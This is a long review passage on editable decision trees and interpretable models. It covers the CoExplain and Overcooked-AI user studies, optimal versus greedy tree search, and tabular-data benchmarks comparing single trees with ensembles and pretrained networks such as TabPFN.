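The hand-editing group may be the same 14 students who took part in the first study. Chen and colleagues use the labels E1 to E14 for both, and they say they analysed the first study's prediction results together with the main experiment's. But they also report assigning participants to the three groups at random, which is hard to reconcile with one group having taken part before CoExplain existed. If the hand-editing group did come from the first study, differences in recruitment or in how the sessions ran could explain some of the differences between groups.

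### Predicting what the model will do

The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the model's output, first without the tree and then with it.

| Task | Read-only | Hand editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

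Both editing groups did significantly better than the read-only group and did not differ significantly from each other. They also rated their understanding of the model's decisions higher. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.69 with hand editing and 1.36 with CoExplain, compared with 0.31 for the read-only group.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the generation effect, the psychological finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. A simpler explanation is that the editing groups were predicting models built from their own rules. One participant remarked, "I know the rule well because I created it." Someone who wrote the rule "high risk if over 60" could predict the model's output for a 65-year-old without remembering the rule unusually well.

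The models also differed in how closely they matched the guideline tree, which every group had studied. The hand-edited trees were an average of 3.13 operations away from it, compared with 13.74 for the read-only group's trees. The editing groups could therefore mostly keep using the rule they had just learned, while the read-only group had to set it aside. A fairer comparison would include people who read, but cannot change, a tree that another participant wrote. If they predicted its output as well as its author did, the editing groups' advantage would come from the match with the guideline rather than from editing.

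The read-only group's result for house prices is especially puzzling. These participants had the tree in front of them, and it was faithful enough that following it would have made them right about 97 per cent of the time, but they were right only 61.9 per cent of the time. Respondents in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues rarely made mistakes on this kind of task. The trees here could be larger, with up to 16 leaves, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The instructions may have contributed, because they asked participants to predict the model's output but also warned that the model could be wrong and told them to use their own judgement. Some people may have answered with the price they believed, or gone back to the guideline tree.

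The team reports that the editing groups had "larger gains" from seeing the tree, which is true for house prices but not overall. For heart disease, the read-only group gained 13.9 percentage points from seeing the tree, compared with 3.6 for hand editing and 9.5 for CoExplain, although the editing groups had less room to improve. The editing groups' clearest advantage was in predicting without the tree, perhaps because writing a tree helps people remember it. This is consistent with later work from the same laboratory. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) developed a computer model of how people reason about explanations, and it reproduced the finding that tree rules are harder to recall and apply than the weights of a linear model.

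Control over an explanation does not seem to improve understanding by itself. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues gave 64 students examples of how a case would have to change for a model to reverse its prediction. One group used fixed settings, another got random settings, and a third chose which features the examples were likely to change. All three could request as many examples as they liked, so they had access to the same amount of information. Average scores for understanding were nearly the same, at 7.73, 7.67 and 7.43 out of 10, but the group with control reported the most frustration.

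Those students controlled only the explanations and never changed the model. The features were labeled only with letters from A to F, so nobody could apply knowledge of the subject. The experiment doesn't show whether writing a rule helps, but it counts against the broader idea that people understand a model better simply because they have something to adjust.

### Accuracy and editing time

Predicting a model's output well has limited value if the model is often wrong. The next table compares the groups' final models and the work that went into them.

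| Average | Read-only | Hand editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Tree edit distance from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing operations | None | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | None | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Editing time | None | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

CoExplain's users spent 53 per cent less time editing than people who edited by hand, and their models were about ten percentage points more accurate on the original data. The program's suggestions moved the trees further from the guideline, but the trees were still much closer to it than the read-only ones.

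On the guideline data, the read-only model did no better than chance, and both editing groups scored over 20 points higher. However, the overall effect of group on this measure was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues used a strict threshold of *p* ≤ 0.002 because they made up to 25 comparisons. They also found a strong effect of the number of editing rounds. Because the read-only group had no rounds, the analysis may not have clearly separated the effect of group from the effect of rounds. The averages favour editing, but this part of the result needs to be replicated.

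For one participant working on the income task, the first tree classified 66.02 per cent of the training cases correctly. CoExplain suggested four edits that raised this to 71.77 per cent. The participant accepted them and made more changes, which lowered accuracy to 68.64 per cent, and CoExplain then raised it to 71.89 per cent. In the next round, the participant's changes again lowered accuracy, CoExplain's suggestions raised it to 73.77 per cent, and the participant accepted the resulting tree.

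Participants accepted 89.74 per cent of the suggested edits. Many had sensible reasons. A pharmacy student, for example, accepted a new threshold for maximum heart rate because they were unfamiliar with the usual values. Others rejected suggestions that dropped features they considered important, such as bathrooms and bedrooms. But one participant didn't insist on keeping a structure, explaining that "the AI will just give me a better one". Accepting suggestions without checking them also saves time, so the shorter editing time does not by itself show that people edited more efficiently.

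### Whether 69.9 per cent is "near-optimal"

Chen and colleagues' description of CoExplain's accuracy as "near-optimal" is hard to defend on the original data. The program recovered 10.1 of the 19.1 percentage points that separated hand editing from the read-only model, or just over half. Its models made 30.1 errors per hundred cases, 43 per cent more than the read-only model's 21.1. The team measured the remaining gap at 0.81 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions.

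Even 78.9 per cent may not be the best possible score, because Chen and colleagues trained the read-only network for only five iterations, to match how they produced the guideline trees. On the guideline data, CoExplain had the highest average of the three groups, but the team does not report a score for a network trained fully on those data, so we do not know how close CoExplain came to the best possible score there.

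The description is more reasonable for a model that has to handle both kinds of case. If future cases were split evenly between the two parts of the data, CoExplain's models would be right 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for hand editing and 64.2 per cent for the read-only model. The read-only model would be the most accurate only if more than about 74 per cent of cases resembled the original data. A hospital that expects its patients to change could reasonably accept lower accuracy on its old records in exchange for higher accuracy on new kinds of case.

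However, CoExplain might get that benefit without a person's edits. A program could convert the guideline tree directly into a network and train it on the original data. The experiment did not include this comparison, so its results cannot show how much of CoExplain's accuracy came from the participants' judgement and how much from the guideline tree they started with.

### From students to working experts

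The built-in disagreement makes the experiment easy to interpret but limits how far its results apply to real models. In the heart task, the team divided the patients by sex and then left sex out of the features. A hospital with records of both men and women would normally train on all of them and include sex as a feature, which would remove much of the mismatch. The experiment is closer to a hospital buying a model trained on another hospital's patients without being able to get those patients' records.

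Participants also received the knowledge they needed in the form of a tree, a few minutes before using it. A cardiologist's knowledge includes exceptions, half-remembered studies and a sense of which readings to distrust, and turning it into splits could take much longer than 3.36 minutes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied lay users, though a few had some medical training, and recommend testing with domain experts.

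The same advantage affects the team's comparison of editing with labelling. Instead of editing a tree, an expert could label cases and let the network learn from them. Chen and colleagues calculated that a network would need labels for 148 of the 460 patients in the heart data to match CoExplain, which would take 16.28 minutes at 6.6 seconds per label. But they took the labels from the guideline tree rather than from people, and measured success by agreement with the guideline. CoExplain's users were given that tree at the start, while the network had to learn it from individual labelled patients. An expert with no tree to start from might find labelling quicker than editing.

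The models were also small. The team limited trees to a depth of four and 16 leaves to keep the task manageable. A full tree of that size has 15 splits and needs at least 30 neurons per layer, and the networks had about 150 neurons in five layers. A full tree of depth 10 would need 20,460 neurons. A computer can handle that easily, so the limit is how much of a tree a person can read. Even small trees may have been difficult for users. In the house price task, accuracy tended to be lower when the distilled tree was more faithful, and Chen and colleagues suggest that users may have put less effort into editing the larger trees that faithfulness required.

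One proposal is to divide a large model into parts that an expert can edit separately. A demonstration converted each step of a cardiology textbook's nine-step method for reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) into a small network. Together, the nine networks predicted 21 diagnoses with 92.02 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 0.836. The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most patients have few of the 21 conditions and a model can score well by usually predicting that a condition is absent. The demonstration uses expert knowledge from the textbook, but no cardiologist edited the result.

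## An experiment in editing a tree against an uneditable neural network

Every participant in the CoExplain experiment could read a tree, and most could change one. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave some people a tree to edit and others a neural network that they could neither read nor change. Paleja had earlier tested how well students read both kinds of model.

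The model in this experiment played Overcooked-AI, a video game in which a person and a program each control a cook in a small kitchen. The cooks collect ingredients, fill pots and deliver soups for a shared score. A round lasts 200 time steps. The researchers made both cooks move at the same time so the program could not raise the score through speed alone.

The researchers wanted an editable partner because existing ones were rigid. In one kitchen, two cooks can save a lot of walking by passing items across a central counter. When a person tried this with a publicly available network, the network's cook stood still for about 80 per cent of the rest of the round and the pair scored 0. When the person instead copied the network's strategy, with each cook circling the kitchen and working alone, they scored 40. The researchers discovered that strategy only by playing repeatedly, and players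 could not change it.

### Thirteen questions and a few actions

The researchers kept their trees small by choosing simple inputs and outputs. Each split tested one of 13 yes-or-no features describing what each cook was holding, the state of the pots and what lay on the counters. A leaf could choose actions such as "get an onion" or "place ingredient on counter", and a separate route planner worked out the steps. A tree that steered a cook square by square would also need splits for positions and obstacles, and would soon be too large to read.

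Yes-or-no features also spare the editor from choosing thresholds, which students in the CoExplain study found difficult. But the editor of such a tree cannot control some decisions. A player who wants the partner to take a longer route and keep out of the way cannot ask for this unless the list of actions includes it. Similarly, if a medical tree had a question about "signs of infection", a physician could move the question but not change which signs count.

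Each leaf held probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of getting an onion and a 30 per cent chance of getting a dish, so even someone who read the tree perfectly could not always tell what the partner would do next. Trees with one fixed action per leaf did not learn to play as well. The researchers reduced this unpredictability by adding a penalty during training that favoured leaves with only a few likely actions.

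### Training a soft tree and making it crisp

Quinlan's greedy method needs past cases with known answers. A cooking game gives only a score, so Paleja and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high scores. As in CoExplain, this training needs splits that change smoothly from no to yes instead of jumping.

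They therefore built on differentiable decision trees, which have the layout of a tree but use soft splits. Each soft split calculates

y = σ(α(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃ − b))

The x's are the 13 features (1 for yes, 0 for no), the w's are weights, and b is a constant. The function σ is the sigmoid that CoExplain also uses, and α sets its steepness. The output y is the share of the decision that goes down the "yes" branch.

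Suppose "a soup is ready" has a weight of 3, "the other cook is holding a dish" has a weight of 1, and the other weights are 0, with b = 2 and α = 1. If a soup is ready and the other cook's hands are empty, y = σ(3 − 2) = 0.73. The split sends 73 per cent of the decision down one branch and 27 per cent down the other. Training can easily adjust such a split, but a person would struggle to read a tree full of them.

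To make the split crisp, the program keeps only the feature with the largest weight and rounds the answer to yes or no. In the example, the split becomes 3x ≥ 2, or x ≥ 0.67. Because x can only be 0 or 1, this is the question "is a soup ready?"

During training too, the program chooses actions using the tree with crisp splits, but it calculates how to adjust the weights as if the splits were still soft. With this shortcut, known as the straight-through trick, the tree people read at the end is the model that played the game. CoExplain's users instead read a distilled copy whose output differed from the network's in a few per cent of cases.

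### Pruning that leaves every decision the same

Small trees learned poorly. The researchers trained trees with 8 to 256 leaves for one of the kitchens, and the larger ones scored higher. They therefore started with 256 leaves (255 splits and a depth of eight) and removed the useless parts afterwards.

The method here, contextual pruning, removes only branches that no situation can reach. The pruned tree therefore has the same action probabilities as the original in every possible situation, whereas ordinary pruning can change predictions. The method works down from the top of the tree and keeps track of the values each feature can still have. If b were 4 in the example above, the split would test whether x is at least 1.33, which is never true, so the "yes" branch could be removed. Similarly, if a split near the top has already confirmed that a soup is ready, a later split with the same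 test has an unreachable "no" branch.

Pruning left two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other. A two-leaf tree has a single split, so the partner in the first kitchen based every choice on one test. The trees shrank this much because training had left nearly all of the 255 splits with a repeated test or an impossible threshold. With 13 features, an eight-level tree could have had eight different tests on every path, leaving nothing to prune. The extra splits may have helped the program search for good rules, but the final rules did not use them.

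### Five kinds of partner

The experiment used two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass each other onions and plates. In Optional Collaboration, each cook can make soup alone. A soup with one ingredient earns 30 points, while a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50. Sharing ingredients takes extra time but makes the mixed soups possible.

Paleja and colleagues recruited 50 people aged 18 to 32 at a university, most of them engineering students, and randomly assigned ten to each kind of partner.

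| Group | Partner | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The player edited the tree and viewed the result |
| Automatic updates | Tree | A program retrained the tree for five minutes to suit the player's recent moves, and the player viewed the result |
| Visible tree | Tree that never changed | The player viewed the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same unchanging tree | The player saw a page that gave them a pause |
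| Network | Neural network that never changed | The player saw a page that gave them a pause |

Players in the editing group could add or remove splits, change the feature a split tested, and change the actions in a leaf or their probabilities. They could expand the tree to a depth of four, with up to 16 leaves, and had no time limit. In the automatic group, the program kept the old tree if the retrained one did worse in simulated games.

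Everyone played a short tutorial and then four rounds in each kitchen, with the kitchens in random order. The researchers told players to aim for the highest score in the fourth round. The session took about 71 minutes on average.

### The network's head start

Before anyone played, the researchers tested the tree and the network in 50 simulated games per kitchen, pairing each model with a partner from its own training. They also wrote two simple strategies by hand for Optional Collaboration, with both cooks following the same program.

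| Average score | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 315 | 171 |
| Network | 403 | 295 |
| Hand-written strategy, cooks work alone | Not tested | 306 |
| Hand-written strategy, cooks share ingredients | Not tested | 408 |

The tree scored 22 per cent less than the network in the first kitchen and 42 per cent less in the second. People who edited the tree therefore began with a much weaker partner than people who played with the network.

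The network's score in the second kitchen is close to that of two cooks who work alone. Paleja and colleagues suggest that this comes from its training method, Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. The network practised with 96 simulated partners, which were early, middling and fully trained versions of 32 programs. About a third of these partners acted more or less at random, and a player does best with such a partner by doing everything alone.

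A few rules written by people who understood the game beat the network by 113 points. This is good evidence that knowledge of a task can improve on the results of training. But two programmed cooks always follow the same plan, so a person paired with one might well score lower.

### What editing gained

The main comparison used each player's best score from the four rounds. The table combines the published results with those in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration* (Paleja, 2023), a doctoral thesis with an earlier account of the same experiment.

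| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Network and editing | Network higher (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Network and automatic updates | Network higher (p < 0.01) | Network higher (p < 0.001) |
| Network and visible tree | Network higher (p < 0.01) | Network higher (p < 0.001) |
| Network and hidden tree | Network higher (p < 0.05) | Network higher (p < 0.001) |
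| Editing and each other tree group | No significant difference | Editing higher (p < 0.05 each) |
| Visible and hidden tree | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In Optional Collaboration, editing improved the tree enough that the network's lead was no longer significant. The two may still have differed in performance, because a real difference can easily go undetected with groups of ten. No group scored close to the 408 points of the hand-written sharing strategy.

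Using the best of four rounds may also overstate the benefit of editing. Players who try a different tree each round will tend to have more varied scores than players whose partner never changes, and more varied scores produce a higher maximum even when the average is the same. The fourth round is a fairer test because players were aiming for a high score in it. In that round, the editing group scored significantly higher than the visible-tree group, but not significantly higher than the groups with automatic updates or a hidden tree.

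Editing may have hurt performance at first in Forced Coordination. The editing group's best scores ranked furthest below the network group's, and the hidden-tree group's ranked closest, although the tree groups did not differ significantly from each other. This order is inferred from the test's p-values, since the groups were the same size and a smaller p-value therefore means a larger gap in rank. Scores in the editing group fell after the first round and then started to recover. By the third and fourth rounds, several editors had beaten the best score of anyone who played with the network, so some people evidently turned a one-question tree into a very good partner, though others made it worse.

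Paleja and colleagues compare the fall and recovery in scores to Tuckman's model of human teams, in which performance drops while members work out their roles. A simpler explanation is that early edits contained mistakes and players corrected them after seeing the results. Four rounds are too few to tell whether scores would have kept rising.

In Optional Collaboration, only the editing and automatic groups scored significantly higher in the fourth round than in the first, but Paleja found no significant difference between the five groups in how much they improved. The experiment offers some evidence that editors got better with practice, but little evidence that they improved more than the other groups.

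### Seeing the tree without editing it

The visible-tree and hidden-tree groups played with the same partner, so comparing them isolates the effect of seeing the tree. Seeing it did not measurably raise scores in either kitchen.

The partner's simplicity may be part of the reason, since a player could probably work out most of a tree with two or three leaves by watching the partner. Knowing the partner's rule also doesn't help much if the rule is poor and the player cannot change it. In the group's earlier Minecraft experiment, experienced players took longer to build a house when they could see explanations of their partner's behaviour, perhaps because reading distracted them from playing.

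Each group also had only ten people, so the comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect. With groups of that size, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations and would usually miss a moderate one. In Optional Collaboration, people who saw the tree described their partner more positively than people who played with the same tree hidden. This does not show that hospital staff who like a readable model will also make better decisions with it.

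### Who could use the editor

Players gave the editing interface an average usability score of 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Some rated it above 75 and others below 35. Users of ChatDT and GAM Changer rated those programs much higher, but these users had more experience with models.

In Optional Collaboration, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more over the four rounds. This result covers all five groups, including people who never saw a tree, so familiarity may reflect a technical background that helps with the game. The result fits the data-mining experts' advantage in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, but it does not show that training people to read trees would make them better editors.

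On questionnaires, the editing and network groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their partners. But when players described their partners in their own words, 49 per cent of the editing group's descriptions in Optional Collaboration were negative and 11 per cent positive, compared with 19 per cent negative and 52 per cent positive for the network. People who have tried to fix a partner may notice more of its faults, or the edited trees may have been worse partners.

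These players resembled domain experts in that they could soon tell what good cooking required. Unlike most experts, they could see the effect of an edit within minutes, whereas a cardiologist who changes a tree for heart disease might wait years to find out whether the change helped. But the players had no professional knowledge to put into the tree, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much an expert's knowledge would add.

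Paleja and colleagues suggest that ordinary language might suit some people better than a diagram of a tree. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests typed corrections with a simulated robot arm. Participants watched the arm move, typed what was wrong and watched it try again, making five corrections in all. By the end, the program had learned the preference the researchers had assigned, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The experiment did not compare typing with editing a tree. Typing is probably easier, but the person has to judge a correction by watching what the robot does next, whereas someone editing a tree can also read the changed rule.

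### How much of the gap comes from using a tree

The two models were trained differently, so the network's lead does not show that trees make worse partners. The network trained with 96 partners, while the tree trained with only one, which was learning at the same time. The tree may therefore have learned behaviour that worked only with that partner. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in starting performance complicates the comparison. Separating the effect of the model type from that of the training would require training a tree with the 96 partners and a network with one.

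Training used only two or three of the 256 available leaves, so the size limit did not hold the tree back either. A better method might have found a stronger tree that was still small enough to read.

Later work in the same game suggests that the training method matters a lot. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write the rules. The model writes one tree that predicts what the other cook will do and another that uses this prediction to choose an action. A program plays a game with these trees and records what happened. The language model then looks for a branch that caused trouble and rewrites it, and the program keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the old one.

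Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting tree in five kitchens, with it controlling each of the two cooks in turn. Paired with six other AI partners, the tree scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all ten settings, averaging 154 points to 109. It beat every neural network in the comparison in nine of the ten. The exception was Forced Coordination with the second cook, where two networks scored higher.

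The rewriting step, which resembles what Paleja's players did by hand, raised the score in eight of the ten settings. In one cramped kitchen, the average rose from 163 to 182. The language model worked from a detailed record of each game, while the players had only their memory of the round. An editing tool could give people a similar record, showing which branch the partner was following when something went wrong.

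This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a tree either, because the language model started with a description of the rules and some worked examples, while the networks had to learn by playing. Zhang and colleagues also tested their trees with human partners, but compared them only with simplified versions of the same method, so their evidence that a readable tree can beat strong networks comes only from games played with other programs.

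## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy

The tree and the network in the cooking game were trained differently, so their scores could not show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. Benchmarks give a fairer comparison because researchers train several kinds of model on the same datasets and test them all on cases left out of training.

The accuracy gap between a readable tree and the best opaque model can have three parts. A small tree may predict less accurately than a large one, a single tree less accurately than a collection of trees, and any tree-based model less accurately than a deep network. Most studies measure only one of these differences, each on its own datasets, so adding up their results would not reliably give the total gap.

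### Pruning a tree that is completely correct

Pruning usually removes splits that fit noise, which can make a tree more accurate. Bohanec and Bratko (1994), in *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, instead started with trees that were completely correct but too detailed to explain, and measured how much accuracy the trees lost with each reduction in size.

Their main example is a chess endgame with a White king, a White rook and a Black king. The tree decides whether a position is legal when it is White's turn. A position is illegal if the Black king is already under attack. The three pieces can be placed on the 64 squares in 262,144 ways, about two-thirds of which are legal.

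| Leaves | What the tree checks | Positions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, and it calls every position legal | about 67% |
| 4 | Whether the kings are next to each other, and whether the rook is in the same column or row as the Black king | 98.45% |
| 5 | Also whether the two White pieces are on the same square | 99.57% |
| 11 | Also whether the White king blocks the rook's attack | 100% |

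The last six leaves deal with only 1,120 positions. A beginner could learn the four-leaf version first and pick up the exceptions later.

Bohanec and Bratko also pruned 534 sets of rules that experts had supplied for decisions such as hiring and investment. In one group of 39, each set covered 27 combinations of answers. On average, a tree with 10 leaves gave the expert's answer for 90 per cent of the combinations, while randomly generated rules of the same dimensions needed about 20 leaves to reach that accuracy. Experts' rules evidently have a structure that a small tree can capture. But accuracy here means agreement with cases the full tree already covers, so it doesn't measure how well a small tree predicts for new patients, which a hospital needs to know.

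### Greedy and optimal search

A small tree's accuracy also depends on the method used to find it. The greedy method never reconsiders a split, whereas an optimal method finds the tree of a given size that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases.

For example, suppose 100 patients took the drug that harms children at a high dose and adults at a low dose, with 25 patients in each combination of age group and dose. Half of each age group and half of each dose group suffered harm, so age and dose each have an information gain of 0. Suppose also that, by chance, 30 of the 50 patients admitted at weekends suffered harm, compared with 20 of the 50 admitted on weekdays. The day of admission then has a gain of 0.03 bits, so the greedy algorithm puts it at the top of the tree.

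If the tree is limited to a depth of two, the greedy algorithm can add only one more split on each side of the first. Neither age nor dose helps on its own, so the tree classifies 60 of the 100 patients correctly. The optimal tree splits on age and then on dose, and classifies all 100 correctly. Without a depth limit, the greedy algorithm can also reach 100, but it has to repeat the age and dose splits on both sides of the useless first split. The resulting tree has seven splits instead of three, and an editor would have to make every later change twice.

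Optimal methods can find the better tree with a rule that refers to itself. For a group of patients *P* and a remaining depth *d* of at least one, the smallest possible number of mistakes is

E(P, d) = min{ mistakes with one leaf, min over all splits of [E(P_yes, d − 1) + E(P_no, d − 1)] }

The algorithm evaluates each question together with the best branches that could go below it. At a depth of zero, the only possible tree is a single leaf.

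Finding an optimal tree is NP-hard, so a program can't try every possible tree on a large problem. But the best branch for a group of patients doesn't depend on the rest of the tree. Patients over 60 with a high heart rate, for example, are the same group whichever question comes first, so the program can work out their best branch once and store it, which saves a lot of work. The program used in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) relies on savings like this. It takes seconds to find the best tree of depth four for 100,000 cases and 50 yes-or-no features, but more than two hours for a million cases and 200 features.

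### Small trees on 109 datasets

Van der Linden and colleagues compared this program with CART, a standard greedy method, on 109 real datasets with two possible outcomes. None of the datasets had more than 50 features or 100,000 cases. With the same depth limit, the program's optimal trees were more accurate than CART's on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five.

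The greedy method was most accurate without a depth limit. Its average accuracy was then marginally higher than that of optimal trees with a depth of at most five, but its trees were five times larger. On these datasets, limiting trees to 32 leaves therefore barely reduced average accuracy, provided that the algorithm searched for the best tree within that limit.

This comparison also explains why earlier researchers disagreed about whether optimal trees are more accurate than greedy ones. Those who found optimal trees more accurate, by one or two points, had mostly given both methods the same depth limit, while those who found them less accurate had let the greedy trees grow deeper.

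A size limit can reduce accuracy much more when there is a lot of data. Van der Linden and colleagues tested three datasets with between 44,000 and 940,000 cases. As they added training cases, greedy trees with no size limit became much more accurate but grew to up to tens of thousands of nodes. Trees with a depth limit of three soon stopped improving. On the electricity dataset, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a greedy tree with over a hundred when both were trained on 10,000 cases. With more cases than that, an expert would have to choose between an easily read tree and a more accurate one.

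Optimal search can also help a hospital when a missed case carries a larger penalty than a false alarm, as in the Statlog heart data, because it can look directly for the tree with the lowest total penalty. A greedy method needs a substitute score for choosing splits. Researchers have proposed many such scores for unequal penalties but haven't found one that is clearly best.

Some optimal and near-optimal programs do less well. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a program for optimal trees produced much smaller trees than the greedy method, but they were very slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times longer to train. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees overfit small datasets unless researchers tune the size limit by testing several sizes on cases held back from training. The choice of program and its settings may therefore matter as much as the choice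 between greedy and optimal search.

### Splits that use curves or words

Another way to keep a tree small is to use more flexible splits. For example, very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so an ordinary tree needs two splits to separate patients at either extreme from the rest. In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) replace the threshold with a curve over the feature's values. Patients go down one branch if the curve is above zero at their temperature and down the other if it is not, so a single split can send both extremes down the same branch.

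To learn such a split, their program first grows a small inner tree on one feature, which divides the feature's values into ranges. It then assigns each range to the left or right branch, moving one range at a time as long as this separates the outcomes better. After doing this for every feature, it keeps the best split. In another version, a split can have three branches.

The table shows average accuracy on new cases across 26 datasets. Only numbers in the same row can be safely compared, because even the ordinary trees have a lower average at depth four than at depth two.

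| Depth limit | Ordinary greedy tree | Curves, two branches | Curves, up to three branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.9% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| 6 | 85.1% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

Curves with two branches added about one percentage point. The three-branch trees gained more, but some of their advantage may come from size, because at depth four they can have 81 leaves, compared with 16 for a tree with two branches per split.

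Each question in the more accurate trees is also harder to read. In one of Upadhya and Cohen's trees, an ordinary tree would need at least three more splits to reproduce each of three splits. A cardiologist would have to study a small graph to see which values go down which branch. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge this drawback and recommend testing the trees with people, which they have not done. A curve could still be convenient for an editor, because it puts everything a split does with body temperature, for example, in one place.

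*A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes decision trees whose questions are easier to read because they use words such as "low", "medium" and "high". A case near a boundary can belong partly to two categories, and experts could define the categories themselves before training. On ten datasets, the trees had an average accuracy of 76.9 per cent, or 79.7 per cent if a program adjusted the boundaries first, compared with 81.8 per cent for CART. Results varied widely between datasets. The version with unadjusted boundaries beat CART by 94.4 to 89.9 per cent on a dataset of wines, but lost by 77.2 to 95.1 per cent on a dataset of 101 animals.

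### One tree against many

Collections of trees usually predict better than single trees because different trees make different mistakes. If three trees are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Real trees gain less because they learn from the same records and share many mistakes. Random forests make the trees less alike by giving each one a random sample of the records and features. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

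A collection of trees can also make finer distinctions than a single tree. The heart tree has five leaves, so it can give at most five different estimates of risk, and a patient's estimate may jump when the patient turns 60. Hundreds of trees with slightly different thresholds make the change much smoother.

For years, large comparisons consistently ranked tree ensembles as the strongest general method for tabular data, according to *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026). But part of their lead over single trees may come from how people train single trees. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) gave a language model tools for building, analysing and changing a decision tree. The model combined its prior knowledge of the subject with the data. On small datasets, the resulting single tree was more accurate than trees from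 CART and newer methods, and competitive with ensembles.

The result is encouraging for domain experts, who also have knowledge that a small dataset lacks. Yakushev and colleagues point out that a person can add information while the tree is being built. However, their result applies only to small datasets, and a language model can test far more versions of a tree than a physician has time to test.

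Other researchers are improving the training of decision trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method that adjusts all of a tree's splits together, as network training adjusts weights. Each split still tests one feature against a threshold. The method in *MotherTree* (2026) improves tree training by first learning from artificial data.

### Networks that have practised on artificial tables

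Deep networks have recently overtaken tree ensembles on tabular data. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053, and tested 16 models on it. Deep networks roughly matched or outperformed boosted trees. By September 2026, the leading models were networks pretrained on large numbers of tables.

One of these is TabPFN. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by the company Prior Labs, describes its latest version. Developers train the network once, on artificial tables. A hospital can then give it a whole table of past patients along with the new ones, and it predicts the new patients' outcomes without further training. The network has 220 million adjustable numbers, compared with 353 for the heart-disease network in the first section.

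TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, which is also used in chess. The rating depends on how often a model beats the others, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it about ten times out of eleven. The table gives some of the ratings from Prior Labs. "Tuned" means that researchers tried many settings and combined the best versions. The last column shows how much a model's error would fall, on average, if a user switched to the best model for each dataset.

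| Model | Type | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Pretrained network with extra computation | 1910 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained network | 1866 | 7.0% |
| RealMLP, tuned | Ordinary deep network | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1404 | 16.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1352 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, default settings | Boosted trees | 1203 | 20.1% |

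TabPFN-3.5 leads the tuned LightGBM by 462 points, so it should win on about 93 per cent of tasks, but this win rate doesn't measure how large the wins are. *Position* (2026) lists the several ways the benchmark measures error. For the 30 datasets with two possible outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If LightGBM has an AUC of 0.900 on one of these datasets, a 16.4 per cent reduction in error raises the AUC to about 0.916. That difference could matter for a screening programme with a million patients, but a small clinic might never notice it.

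Prior Labs' report does not rate any single decision tree. Single trees usually do worse than boosted trees, so a readable tree would probably rank below every model in the table, but exactly how far below the top model is unknown.

The CoExplain experiment allows a rough comparison on three small tasks. Its distilled trees agreed with the networks on about 97 per cent of cases, so the two could not differ in accuracy by more than about three points. However, the networks were small and had little training, and a model like TabPFN might have beaten both.

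### Why trees fail on images, sound and free text

All of these benchmarks use tables, where each column already means something, whereas a single pixel value in an image means almost nothing. A chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would give a tree a million features, and a split could only test whether one pixel is brighter than some value. If the patient stands a centimetre further to the left, that pixel shows a different part of the lung.

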